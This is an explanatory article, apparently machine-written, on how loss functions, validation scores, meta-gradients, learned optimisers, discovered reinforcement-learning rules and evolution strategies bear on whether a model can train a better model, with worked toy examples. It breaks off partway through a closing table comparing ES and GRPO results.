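# Loss functions and self-improvement: can a model train a better model by optimising a score?

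## What a loss function measures, and what "a better model" means

A loss function turns a model's outputs on a set of examples into one number, which is lower when the outputs are better. Most machine learning consists of choosing a loss function and having a computer adjust the model in many small steps until the number is low. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get much of their ability from being trained to predict the next piece of a text. The loss for this task depends on how much probability the model gave to the piece that came next.

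Training also involves choices that it does not optimise, such as how large the steps are and which texts to include. A program can search over these choices by training a model under each one and keeping the model with the best result. If the program proposing the choices is itself a trained model, the search becomes a form of self-improvement, which researchers call *recursive* when the improved system runs the next round. Whether a score is enough to produce such improvement depends first on what the score measures.

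### Loss on the examples and loss on new cases

Consider a model with one adjustable number, a weight w, that predicts y as w times x. The training data are two examples: x = 1 with y = 2, and x = 2 with y = 3. A common loss is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between prediction and truth:

L(w) = ½ [(w − 2)² + (2w − 3)²]

At w = 1 the model predicts 1 and 2, misses by 1 each time, and has a loss of 1. The derivative of the loss for this model is 5w − 8. At w = 1 it is −3, so a slightly larger w gives a smaller loss. Gradient descent multiplies the derivative by a setting called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−3) = 1.3, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.325. Further steps take w towards 1.6, where the derivative is zero and the loss is 0.1, the lowest this model can reach on these two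 examples. *Learning Without Training* (2026) works through the same kind of update for a small neural network. A large language model has billions of weights, with one derivative for each.

The answers to the training examples are already known, so a low loss on them is useful only if it carries over to other cases. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) distinguishes the empirical risk, the average loss on the sample, from the population risk, the expected loss on a new case from the same source. The difference between them is the generalisation gap. A computer can calculate the empirical risk exactly but can only estimate the population risk, and the estimate has to come from cases not used in training.

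Suppose the rule behind the two examples is y = x + 1, and a new case has x = 3 and y = 4. The fully trained weight of 1.6 predicts 4.8, a squared error of 0.64. The weight after one training step, 1.3, predicts 3.9, a squared error of 0.01. The later steps lowered the loss on the training examples but raised it on the new one. This is overfitting, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* defines as fitting the training data more closely than the distribution behind them.

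To catch overfitting, developers hold some examples back as a validation set and use them to choose between models. *Testing for Overfitting* (Schmidt, 2023) describes the usual practice of computing the loss on the held-back examples during training and stopping when it begins to rise. Schmidt adds that this often works but that its justification is usually heuristic. The training loss cannot be used this way because the standard statistical guarantees assume that the model does not depend on the data used to test it.

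### Bits per byte

For language models a common validation score is bits per byte. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and before each token it gives a probability to every entry in that vocabulary. The loss for one token is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 costs 3. Adding up the bits over a whole text and dividing by its length in bytes (in plain English text, one letter is one byte) gives:

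bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × (average bits per token)

*Byte Language Models* (2026), for instance, computes this on 18,523 documents that the developers of OLMo 3, an open language model, used as a held-out set. The documents include web text, books, code and other material.

*Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analyses a public contest of the same name that OpenAI launched in March 2026. Entrants had to train the best language model they could in under ten minutes on eight graphics processors, with code and weights together no larger than 16 megabytes. In six weeks the best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 bits per byte. About a fifth of that fall, 0.032, came from a change in the scoring procedure, without any change to a model. The original procedure split the validation text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so models had almost no context for predicting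 the first tokens of each block. Entrants switched to an overlapping window that provided 960 tokens of context before every scored token. The change was legitimate because the models do predict better with more context, but two scores in bits per byte are comparable only if the same scoring procedure produced both.

Vocabularies raise a similar problem because bits per byte is not neutral between them, though researchers often treat it as neutral, as Paudel and Sheshappanavar do. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show this with untrained models in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. An untrained model gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary about the same probability, so each token takes about log₂ V bits to encode. A larger vocabulary raises that number and also splits the text into fewer tokens, but the two effects do not cancel out. In the contest, the baseline vocabulary of 1,024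 tokens covered about 2.4 bytes per token, and a later one of 8,192 covered about 3.7. An untrained model would therefore score about 4.2 bits per byte (10 ÷ 2.4) with the small vocabulary and about 3.5 (13 ÷ 3.7) with the large one.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also tested 85 trained versions of one network, which used the same training documents but different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Lower bits per byte correlated only weakly with better task scores. The strongest correlation, −0.30 on a set of school-level maths problems, accounts for less than a tenth of the variance. Noise explains some of this weakness, because task scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as widely across tokenizers as across repeated runs. The result also doesn't show how closely bits per byte tracks ability among models that share a tokenizer.

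### Learners and loops

A learner is a procedure that takes data and returns a trained model. *The Method of Gaps* (2024) formally defines it as a probability distribution over models for each dataset, which allows for the randomness in most training, such as random starting weights. The training recipe is everything that fixes a training run: the architecture (how the network's parts connect), the data, the loss, the update rule and the settings. Two learners that differ only in learning rate can return different models.

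Searching over learners takes two nested loops. The inner loop trains a model under one recipe. The outer loop changes the recipe and runs the inner loop again. If φ stands for the recipe and θ(φ) for the weights that training under it returns, the outer loop looks for the φ with the lowest validation loss L_val(θ(φ)). The one-weight model is small enough to show a complete search. Let the inner loop be a single step of gradient descent from w = 1, let the outer loop try four learning rates, and let the case x = 3, y = 4 serve as the validation set:

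| Learning rate | Weight after one step | Training loss | Validation loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.606 | 0.303 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.325 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 6.76 |

A search on training loss would keep 0.2, while one on validation loss keeps 0.1. Each row requires one full run of the inner loop.

### Three meanings of "self-improvement"

The claim that an AI system improved itself may mean that it got better at a task, that it produced a better model, or that it produced a system that is better at producing models. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) distinguish these meanings in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* using a hypothetical coding agent (a language model that writes and edits software) that keeps submitting patches it has not tested.

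The agent might add an instruction to its own prompt to run the tests before submitting. It then does its task better, but the way models are trained hasn't changed. Or it might rewrite the rule that selects training examples, so that the next training run includes more corrected cases of missed tests. If the new rule works, that run produces a better model. Or the agent might rewrite its procedure for revising such rules, so that instead of adjusting one rule based on a count of failures, it searches over several candidate rules and tests each in a trial run. Only this third change alters the improver, meaning the whole system that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep.

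Pu and colleagues reserve the term recursive self-improvement for processes that include the last kind of change, and require that later rounds use the revised procedure. Most existing methods for automating machine learning don't meet that standard. The program Auto-sklearn, for example, picks algorithms and settings for a dataset but doesn't change its own search procedure. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy drew a similar distinction in 2015 between "weak" systems that optimise within a fixed framework and "strong" ones that improve their own ability to improve. According to the same paper, no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form.

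AI companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. Some count any feedback from an AI system into model development, while others count only a fully autonomous process, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times from September 2026. In the report, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. By the broader definition, recursive self-improvement has therefore been under way for some time.

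The distinction is also less clear when the trained model is itself the proposer, the part of the improver that suggests changes. New weights then change the improver too, even if nobody intended it. They may not make it better at improving models, since the training may have raised some other ability.

### What can change, and what stays the same

An improver can change a model's weights directly by training it further, or it can change the data, the update rule, the loss or the architecture. Changes of the second kind take effect only when someone runs the inner loop again. The loss needs special care because it is also used to measure the model. Halving every loss value would make every model look twice as good without improving any of them, so an outer loop that can edit the loss needs a separate score that it cannot edit.

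Optimisation can also target the harness, which is the prompts, memory, tools and control code that make a language model an agent, able to take actions as well as produce text. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the harness the scaffold and write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is everything around them. Editing Σ does not change θ. They say harness edits are typically faster and easier to undo, while weight updates take more computation and make the agent's gains lasting. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that edits the harness until the gains level off and then trains the weights.

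Some apparent improvements do not change the model that the next user gets. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) classes a change as merely local if the system makes it within one episode and does not retain it, as when a model rereads its draft and corrects a mistake.

However, an agent can change how it improves itself even when the underlying model's weights are fixed. Hyperagents, a system that both *SIA* and Pu and colleagues discuss, lets an agent do this by editing its own improvement procedure. Any gain from these edits belongs to the agent, and it may disappear when someone uses the model without the agent's harness.

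### The argument in four premises

The case for self-improvement by optimising a score needs four things to be true:

1. Some computable score ranks learners.
2. A search can find higher-scoring learners at an affordable cost.
3. The higher score reflects more capability outside the test.
4. The more capable model is a better improver, by enough for the process to continue.

Ranking learners is, in one sense, ordinary practice. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the field's basic method as splitting the data, letting competitors do anything they like with the training part, and ranking their models on the test part. But this test scores a single model, and a learner may return a different model on each run. Ranking learners therefore requires either averaging scores over runs or finding a gap too large for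 chance to explain.

Trying four learning rates took four training runs, but ten settings with four possible values each allow 4¹⁰ combinations, a little over a million. Training a model for every combination is infeasible for large models, so a practical search needs information about which combinations to try. One source of that information is the meta-gradient, the derivative of a trained model's score with respect to a choice in its training recipe.

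The third premise matters because any score is a proxy for the capability one wants, and an outer loop can improve the score without improving the capability. The learning-rate search would have done this on a small scale if it had ranked its candidates by training loss.

The fourth premise has the longest history. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one in turn. He called the outcome an "intelligence explosion".

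As Ren and colleagues note, Good gave no algorithm for this. He also defined his machine as superior at everything, including machine design, whereas a score measures only what its test covers. After the search, for example, the one-weight model fits the validation case far better than before, but it is no better at choosing learning rates, because it never chose any.

A model that gets better at improving models may still not get better by enough. Suppose each round's gain is r times the previous one. If the first round adds 10 points and r is 0.5, the next rounds add 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20. If r is 1, the gains stay the same size, and if r is above 1, they grow, which is compounding. Real gains need not follow a fixed ratio, and a benchmark point is not a natural unit of capability, so r only illustrates what "enough" means. Good's reasoning gives grounds for thinking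 that a next improvement exists, but it does not establish the value of r.

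## Optimising the learner itself by gradient

Each trial in the search over four learning rates returned a single number, which didn't show whether the next trial should use a higher or lower rate. If the validation loss varies smoothly with the learning rate, a computer can calculate the slope and follow it downhill, as gradient descent does for the weights.

The problem then has two levels, because the trained weights θ(φ) are themselves the result of an optimisation under the recipe φ:

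minimise L_val(θ(φ)) over φ, where θ(φ) comes from minimising L_train under φ

The meta-gradient, the derivative of L_val(θ(φ)) with respect to φ, exists only for choices that vary continuously, which excludes the number of layers. Continuous choices include the learning rate, the weight each training example gets in the loss, and the weights of a small network that computes the updates.

### A meta-gradient by hand

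Take a model with one weight w and the loss ½aw², where a sets how steeply the loss curves. To keep the example short, let the same loss serve for training and validation. The derivative of the loss is aw, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives:

new weight = w − ηaw = (1 − ηa)w

new loss = ½a(1 − ηa)²w²

derivative of the new loss in η = −a²(1 − ηa)w²

With a = 2, w = 1 and η = 0.1, the new weight is 0.8, the new loss is 0.64 and the derivative is −3.2. The derivative is negative, so a larger learning rate would have given a lower loss. An outer step of size 0.05 moves η to 0.1 + 0.05 × 3.2 = 0.26. Training again from w = 1 with this rate gives a weight of 0.48 and a loss of 0.23.

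For a real network, software applies the same chain rule, working backwards from the validation loss through every training step. One backward pass gives the derivative for every continuous choice in the recipe and takes a small multiple of the computation used by the training run. This matters for the second premise, that the search is feasible. Trying every combination of ten settings would take far too many runs, but one run and its backward pass show which way to adjust all ten. The derivatives describe only the effect of small changes, so following them can lead to a recipe that no small change improves, even though a very different recipe would do better.

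Gradients can also optimise the choice of data. In the learning-rate search, one step at a rate of 0.1 left the weight at 1.3, just short of the 1.33 that fits the validation case exactly. We can now give each of the two training examples its own multiplier in the loss, starting at 1. The derivative of the validation loss is −0.06 with respect to the first multiplier and −0.12 with respect to the second. A small increase in either multiplier would therefore lower the validation loss, and the same increase in the second would lower it about twice as much.

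Someone still has to choose the size of the outer step. Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, learn that setting by gradient descent too, then learn the setting that controls it, and so on through a stack of optimisers. The choice at the top mattered less as the stack grew taller. This saves the user some tuning, but also suggests that each added level has less left to improve.

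### Why long training runs break the method

A real training run has thousands of steps or more. After T steps from w = 1, the toy model's weight is (1 − ηa)ᵀ, and the derivative of its loss in η is −a²T(1 − ηa)²ᵀ⁻¹. At η = 1.1 every step multiplies the weight by −1.2, so it overshoots zero and lands further away each time. The derivative grows with it:

| Training steps | Derivative at η = 0.1 | Derivative at η = 1.1 |
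| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −3.2 | 4.8 |
| 10 | −0.58 | 1,278 |
| 50 | −0.00000005 | about 14 billion |

At η = 1.1 the derivative has the right sign, since a smaller learning rate would help, but it is too large to be useful. After ten training steps, one outer update with a step size of 0.05 would move the learning rate from 1.1 to about −63. At η = 0.1 the derivative shrinks towards zero, which does no harm here because the loss has almost vanished too. A large network has many directions with different curvatures, and a learning rate that is stable in one may be unstable in another. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) cites exploding and vanishing gradients as the reason researchers in the field have turned to estimating meta-gradients from random perturbations.

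Memory is a separate obstacle. To work backwards through training, the software needs the weights from every step, and storing all those copies for a model with billions of weights would take far too much memory.

A common remedy for both problems is truncation, which means differentiating through only a short stretch of training, perhaps 50 steps, and adjusting the recipe to do well over that stretch. The drawback is that truncation favours choices that bring quick improvements.

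A model with two weights shows how. Each weight has its own loss of the form ½aw². The first has a curvature of 1 and noisy gradients, with a random error of variance 1 at every step, much as real gradients are noisy when each step uses only a few examples. The noise makes this weight jitter around its best value, and a higher learning rate makes the jitter larger. The second weight has a curvature of 0.01 and no noise, so it moves slowly unless the learning rate is high. Start when the first weight has settled into its jitter at a learning rate of 0.5 and the second is still at 10, far from its best value of 0. The expected total loss is then:

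| Learning rate from here on | After 1 step | After 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.662 | 0.170 |
| 0.05 | 0.651 | 0.316 |

A search that looks one step ahead picks the lower rate, 0.05, because it starts reducing the jitter immediately. After 500 steps, however, that choice leaves nearly twice the loss, because the second weight has moved less than a quarter of the way to zero.

*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) analyses a noisy problem of this kind and traces the bias to the combination of noise and unequal curvature. If either is missing, the greedy schedule, which minimises the loss one step ahead, is also the best overall. Most neural network training has both, and the paper's experiments with neural networks showed the same bias.

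How much the bias affects the final results seems to depend on the problem. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) compares short-horizon methods with the full derivative on training runs of 200 to 1,000 steps, which are short enough to differentiate from start to finish. On three small data sets of numerical measurements, the full derivative gave substantially better final results. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the results were about equal. The paper's tentative explanation is that on harder data the search gets stuck in recipes of similar quality whichever horizon it uses.

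### Differentiating through whole runs

Software can also save memory without truncation by storing a few snapshots of the run and repeating parts of the training to recompute the rest, though this takes more computing time. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) describes REPLAY, an algorithm that combines automatic differentiation with an efficient data structure to calculate exact meta-gradients for models with billions of parameters over thousands of training steps.

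For standard training procedures, the validation loss can be so jagged as a function of the recipe that even its exact slope at one point gives little information about what a real change would do. Engstrom and colleagues therefore redesign the training procedure to make this function smoother ("metasmooth", in their term) before they follow the meta-gradient. This means the method needs some control over the inner loop, and the recipes it can search are chosen partly because they suit gradient search.

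Metagradient descent's strongest results are in choosing data. DataComp-small is a competition to select training data for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Metagradient descent improved performance by twice as much as the previous leading entry had. It also selected fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, Google's language model with about two billion parameters, and the resulting model did better than models trained on all the data or on data chosen by existing methods. Here the outer loop produces a better model, but the selection method stays the same.

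A set of data weights covers only the examples in the original pool. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) extends metagradient descent by learning a function that assigns a weight to any example. Developers can learn the function once and apply it to data that arrives later, even if they retrain the model repeatedly.

Other researchers avoid a long inner loop. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) describes a language model that takes one gradient step on a document to answer questions about it. A plain gradient step mostly teaches the model to reproduce the document's wording. The outer training therefore adjusts the starting values and step sizes of a small set of added weights until a single step on the raw text also improves the answers. Because the inner loop is only one step long, the derivative can't explode over many steps.

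Even short inner loops use a lot of memory in large language models. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) addresses this by estimating derivatives with central differences. The method measures the loss slightly to either side of the current point and divides the change by the distance between the two points. In the one-step toy example, the loss is 0.6724 at η = 0.09 and 0.6084 at η = 0.11. Dividing the change by 0.02 gives −3.2, which matches the exact derivative. The paper also trains only a small set of added weights, because each measurement involves shifting the model's weights up and down.

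### Learned optimisers

A more ambitious approach is to learn the update rule itself. A learned optimiser feeds each gradient, usually with some record of earlier gradients, into a small neural network that outputs the change to the weight. This network replaces the step of multiplying the gradient by a learning rate. The recipe φ is then the network's weights, which the outer loop trains over many practice runs to lower the loss, often summed over each whole run.

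In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) used an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next, as the optimiser. Their optimisers beat general-purpose, hand-designed ones on the tasks they were trained for and also worked on new tasks with a similar structure.

In *VeLO* (2022), Metz, Harrison and colleagues scaled the idea up at Google. For each block of weights, an LSTM generates a smaller network that computes each weight's update. The team compared VeLO with Adam, a widely used optimiser that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. On half of the tasks in the team's test suite, Adam with a tuned learning rate needed at least four times as many steps as VeLO to reach the same loss, and on 14% it needed more than sixteen times as many. VeLO had no settings to tune, but *Is Scaling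 Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that the user has to specify the number of training steps at the start.

VeLO's outer training took 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip). In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) estimate that this was about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. That much computation is worthwhile only if many later training runs benefit. But VeLO failed to generalise to models above 600 million parameters, where saving computation would matter most. When Moudgil and colleagues used it to train agents to play Atari games, their scores levelled off well below those of agents trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

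Moudgil and colleagues trained their optimiser, Celo2, in 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks with 8 by 8 pixel images, in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. They then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than the networks in those tasks. The model reached a lower loss with Celo2 than with AdamW or VeLO. On Atari, Celo2 roughly matched AdamW.

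Celo2 manages this partly by leaving less of the update rule to be learned. The network supplies only the raw update. The user sets the learning rate, and fixed code rescales every update to a standard size. Celo2 also borrows a step from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimiser, to even out each update across the directions of a weight matrix. The rescaling is one hand-written line, but it has a large effect. In a simpler version of Celo2 tested on a language model with 30 million parameters, the loss was 3.812 with the rescaling and 3.961 without it.

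On a language model with 124 million parameters, Celo2 finished slightly behind Muon with its default setting. It finished ahead when its updates were scaled down to match Muon's, with a loss of 3.35588 against 3.35636. That gap of 0.0005 is much smaller than the 0.012 between Celo2's two settings, so the comparison does not establish that the learned part is better than the hand-designed part it replaced.

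Huang and colleagues focused on the short-horizon problem. Their method, ELO, saves the state of a practice run at its lowest loss, just before training stalls or diverges, and often starts the next run from there. This shifts effort from the early steps, which the optimiser learns quickly, to the later ones where it fails. Starting from difficult points made the outer training unstable, so the learned optimiser first imitates a hand-designed expert optimiser and gradually takes over from it. Muon was the best expert for the ELO version of Celo2. AdamW, another established optimiser, trained the learned optimiser's own weights.

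The result, ELO-Celo2, took less than 7 GPU-hours to train. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, an image transformer trained with it reached 76.4% accuracy, against 74.0% with AdamW, and an older type of network reached 76.1% against 75.8%. The learned optimisers needed heavier random alteration of the training images to avoid overfitting, so the comparison used the amount that suited each optimiser. On language models with 30 and 124 million parameters, ELO-Celo2 finished with a lower loss than AdamW and Muon, but at 1.3 billion parameters Muon was best. Huang and colleagues say their optimisers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones, and suspect that four tiny practice tasks are too few.

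Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, train an optimiser with even less compute, 0.87 GPU-hours. The optimiser keeps averages of past gradients over different spans of time, and a network with about 37,000 weights decides how much each average contributes to the next update. It was trained on runs of 160 steps, on networks with fewer than 10,000 weights. When it was then used to train a small language model for 100,000 steps, the model reached a loss of 3.463, compared with 3.810 using Adam.

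But Adam ran on default settings throughout, so the comparison tests convenience more than quality. On a second small language model, the losses were 4.250 and 4.268. In timing tests for that model, each step took 2.3 times as long when the learned optimiser handled all the weights, so Adam could have taken more than twice as many steps in the same time. In both language models, Choi and colleagues also trained the input and output layers with Adam rather than the learned optimiser.

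The compute needed to find a learned optimiser has fallen from thousands of TPU-months to a few GPU-hours. The gains over a well-tuned, up-to-date alternative are small and have not yet held up at the scale of a modern language model.

### Learned rules for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives rewards. Nobody supplies the correct actions, so the update rule must specify what the agent predicts and how its behaviour changes after each reward. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, trains a network to predict the future reward of each action. The training target is the reward just received plus the predicted value of the next state.

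*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) introduced a way to learn both what an agent predicts and how it learns from the prediction. A Google DeepMind team followed it in 2025 with DiscoRL, a much larger system published in *Nature*. Each DiscoRL agent outputs action probabilities and extra predictions that have no assigned meaning (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *disco rl*, 2025). A second network, the meta-network, reads the agent's outputs and rewards and sets targets for the outputs, and the agent moves its outputs towards these targets. Many agents learn in parallel, each in its own environment but all with the same meta-network. The system then estimates how well the agents perform and differentiates back through their updates to find how the meta-network should change.

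The meta-network starts with random weights and is no use for training an agent. By the end, some of the predictions had acquired meanings that nobody had designed, such as signalling that a large reward was coming. Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections of games that had not been used to discover it. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rules matched or beat the state of the art on several benchmarks, and that the rules improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied. Discovering Disco103 took 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours.

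Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, tested the released Disco103 rule under quite different conditions. The agents were small networks that read a short list of numbers, such as the contents of the game console's memory, instead of screen images. They trained for 4 million steps, where the published Atari tests used 200 million. Gaspard also discovered a new rule with the same method on sixteen artificial games, in which random neural networks determined what each action did and what it earned. The table gives mean final scores over five agents, higher being better:

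| Game | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on two of six games. On Breakout it did hardly better than the untrained rule, even though Breakout is one of the 57 Atari games used to discover Disco103. The small agents and short runs may account for much of this, so the result doesn't contradict the published scores. But it shows that an update rule's performance can depend on the kind of agent it trains as well as on the game.

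Gaspard's own rule shows transfer more clearly. On four artificial games not used to discover it, the rule closed an average of 96% of the gap between random play and DQN's score. On the six human-designed games, it beat the untrained rule every time but never reached DQN's score. The rule generalised well to new games from the same generator, but much less well to games from elsewhere. Gaspard made only one discovery run, with a far smaller budget than DeepMind's, and cannot tell whether the shortfall comes from too little variety or too little training.

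Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, paired a Disco103 agent with a partner that was also learning. In short training runs on a navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.066. But when they paired the trained agent with the original, untrained partner, the score was 0.119 lower than before training. The agent itself had become slightly worse, and the partner's improvement had more than made up for it.

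Disco103 trailed MAPPO, a hand-designed method for teams, in short runs, but after eight times as many training steps it overtook MAPPO on the team's score and on results with unfamiliar partners. In a cooking game, MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with their usual partners but 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. A rule discovered with single agents can therefore do better than a hand-designed one in some team settings.

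### Learners that arise from ordinary training

A learner can also appear without anyone writing an outer loop. Suppose a network reads sequences of coin flips and predicts each flip from the earlier ones. Every sequence comes from a different coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The training loss is the usual prediction loss in bits. The prediction with the lowest expected loss, after h heads in n flips, is a standard result in probability:

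chance of heads = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

This formula gives 1/2 before any flips and 0.75 after 8 heads in 10. A network that reaches the minimum loss must compute this formula or an equivalent one. Although its weights no longer change, the network takes data about a new coin and returns a predictor for that coin, so it fits the definition of a learner. Researchers call this in-context learning because the data are in the network's input, or context.

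The two loops are still there, with ordinary training as the outer loop and the network's processing of a sequence as the inner loop. Each flip also serves as a validation test, because the network predicts the outcome before receiving it. The training loss therefore already rewards learning that carries over to new flips of the same coin.

The same approach works for agents. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* trains an LSTM to uncover tiles on a 7 by 7 board, using a standard reinforcement-learning loss. The LSTM earns a point for each red tile and loses one for each blue tile. At each step it receives its previous action and reward along with the board. Its memory can then record which guesses uncovered red tiles on the current board, so its later choices can depend on those results while its weights stay fixed.

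Large language models also train on sequences, and each document has its own vocabulary, style and subject, which the model can pick up from the earlier text. A trained model can often continue a pattern from a few examples in its prompt. It loses what it picks up this way when the context ends, unless someone stores it or uses it in later training.

In-context learners also inherit the limits of their training tasks. Suppose every coin in training had a chance of heads of either 0.3 or 0.7. The best prediction is then always a mixture of those two values. If a network that had learned this rule perfectly were given a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, its prediction would settle at 0.7, however many flips it saw. Its loss would be about 0.58 bits per flip, twice the 0.29 bits of a correct prediction. The network trained on all kinds of coins would approach 0.29. The first network's training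 loss would not show this difference, because its predictions were the best possible on its own coins.

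## Random mutation and selection compared with gradients

Mutation and selection require only a score, whereas a gradient exists only where the score varies smoothly with whatever the search adjusts. The basic algorithm copies the current candidate several times with random changes, scores each copy, keeps the best candidate and repeats.

The one-weight model with two training examples has a loss of 1 at w = 1. If random changes produce the weights 0.8 and 1.3, with losses of 1.7 and 0.325, selection keeps 1.3. Gradient descent reached the same weight from the slope alone, without trying 0.8. This saves little with one weight, because a random change goes the right way half the time, but the saving grows with the number of weights.

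### The cost of random probes

Evolution strategies (ES) are a family of methods that apply mutation to lists of numbers, such as a network's weights. The original version, from the 1960s, compared one parent with one mutated copy and kept the better of the two. Modern versions use every copy, moving the weights by an average of all the mutations in which higher-scoring ones count for more. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, scored each mutation together with its opposite. Let F be the score (higher is better), θ the weights, σ the size of the mutations and ε a list of d random numbers from a standard bell curve. One such mirrored probe contributes:

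ε × [F(θ + σε) − F(θ − σε)] / 2σ

The gradient estimate is the average of this over n probes. Its accuracy is easiest to calculate if the score is locally linear, meaning that a small change raises the score in proportion to how far the change moves along the gradient g. The fraction then reduces to g·ε, which measures how far uphill the random mutation ε points.

Give g a length of 1 and write u for g·ε. Each probe contributes u² along the gradient, which averages 1. It also contributes u times each of the d − 1 random numbers at right angles to the gradient. These sideways parts cancel out in the long run, but after n probes their squared length is still (d − 1)/n on average. The squared length along the gradient averages 1 + 2/n, so the total is 1 + (d + 1)/n. The cosine of the angle between estimate and gradient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 at right angles, is therefore about:

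1 / √(1 + (d + 1)/n)

For a model with a million weights, this gives:

| Probes | Cosine with the true gradient |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.71 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.95 |

Each probe takes two forward passes, which are runs of the model without backpropagation. Salimans and colleagues estimate that leaving out backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation, so an exact gradient takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes. A million probes therefore take two million forward passes and still find a worse direction than the exact gradient.

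A poor direction still allows some progress if the step is small. Suppose the loss is a bowl that curves equally in all d directions. If a direction estimated from n probes has cosine c with the gradient, the best step along it removes a fraction c² of the loss, or about n/(n + d + 1). Halving the loss then takes between 0.7d and d probes, whether the search uses them for one accurate step or many rough ones. With the exact gradient, one step of the right size reaches the minimum.

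When the search is over training recipes, d is the number of choices in the recipe, not the number of weights in the model. For ten continuous settings, ten probes require twenty training runs and give an estimate with a cosine of 0.69 to the true gradient, while a meta-gradient requires one run and a backward pass through it. Twenty runs are practical if each is short. A recipe with a separate multiplier for each of a million training examples would need about a million probes, or about two million training runs.

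### Thirty mutants for billions of weights

Salimans and colleagues used ES to train small networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games. On most of the games, ES matched the final performance of A3C, an established reinforcement-learning method, but used three to ten times as much data. Its main advantage was speed, because computers that share their random seeds can regenerate one another's mutations and need to exchange only scores. With 1,440 processor cores, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in 10 minutes, compared with about 11 hours on a single 18-core machine.

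Language models have thousands of times more weights, so by the calculation above they should be too large for this method. But in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned every weight of models with up to 8 billion parameters using only 30 mutated copies per step. Each copy answered the training questions, and the update weighted its mutation by how far its score was above or below the average. The task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

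Across seven models, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points and GRPO by 21.4. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that has the model write several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two of the models and found GRPO ahead. The table shows accuracy on Countdown in per cent, with the better of Qiu and colleagues' two GRPO set-ups:

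| Model and method | Qiu and colleagues | Abdi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, ES | 37.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 14.8 | 56.4 |
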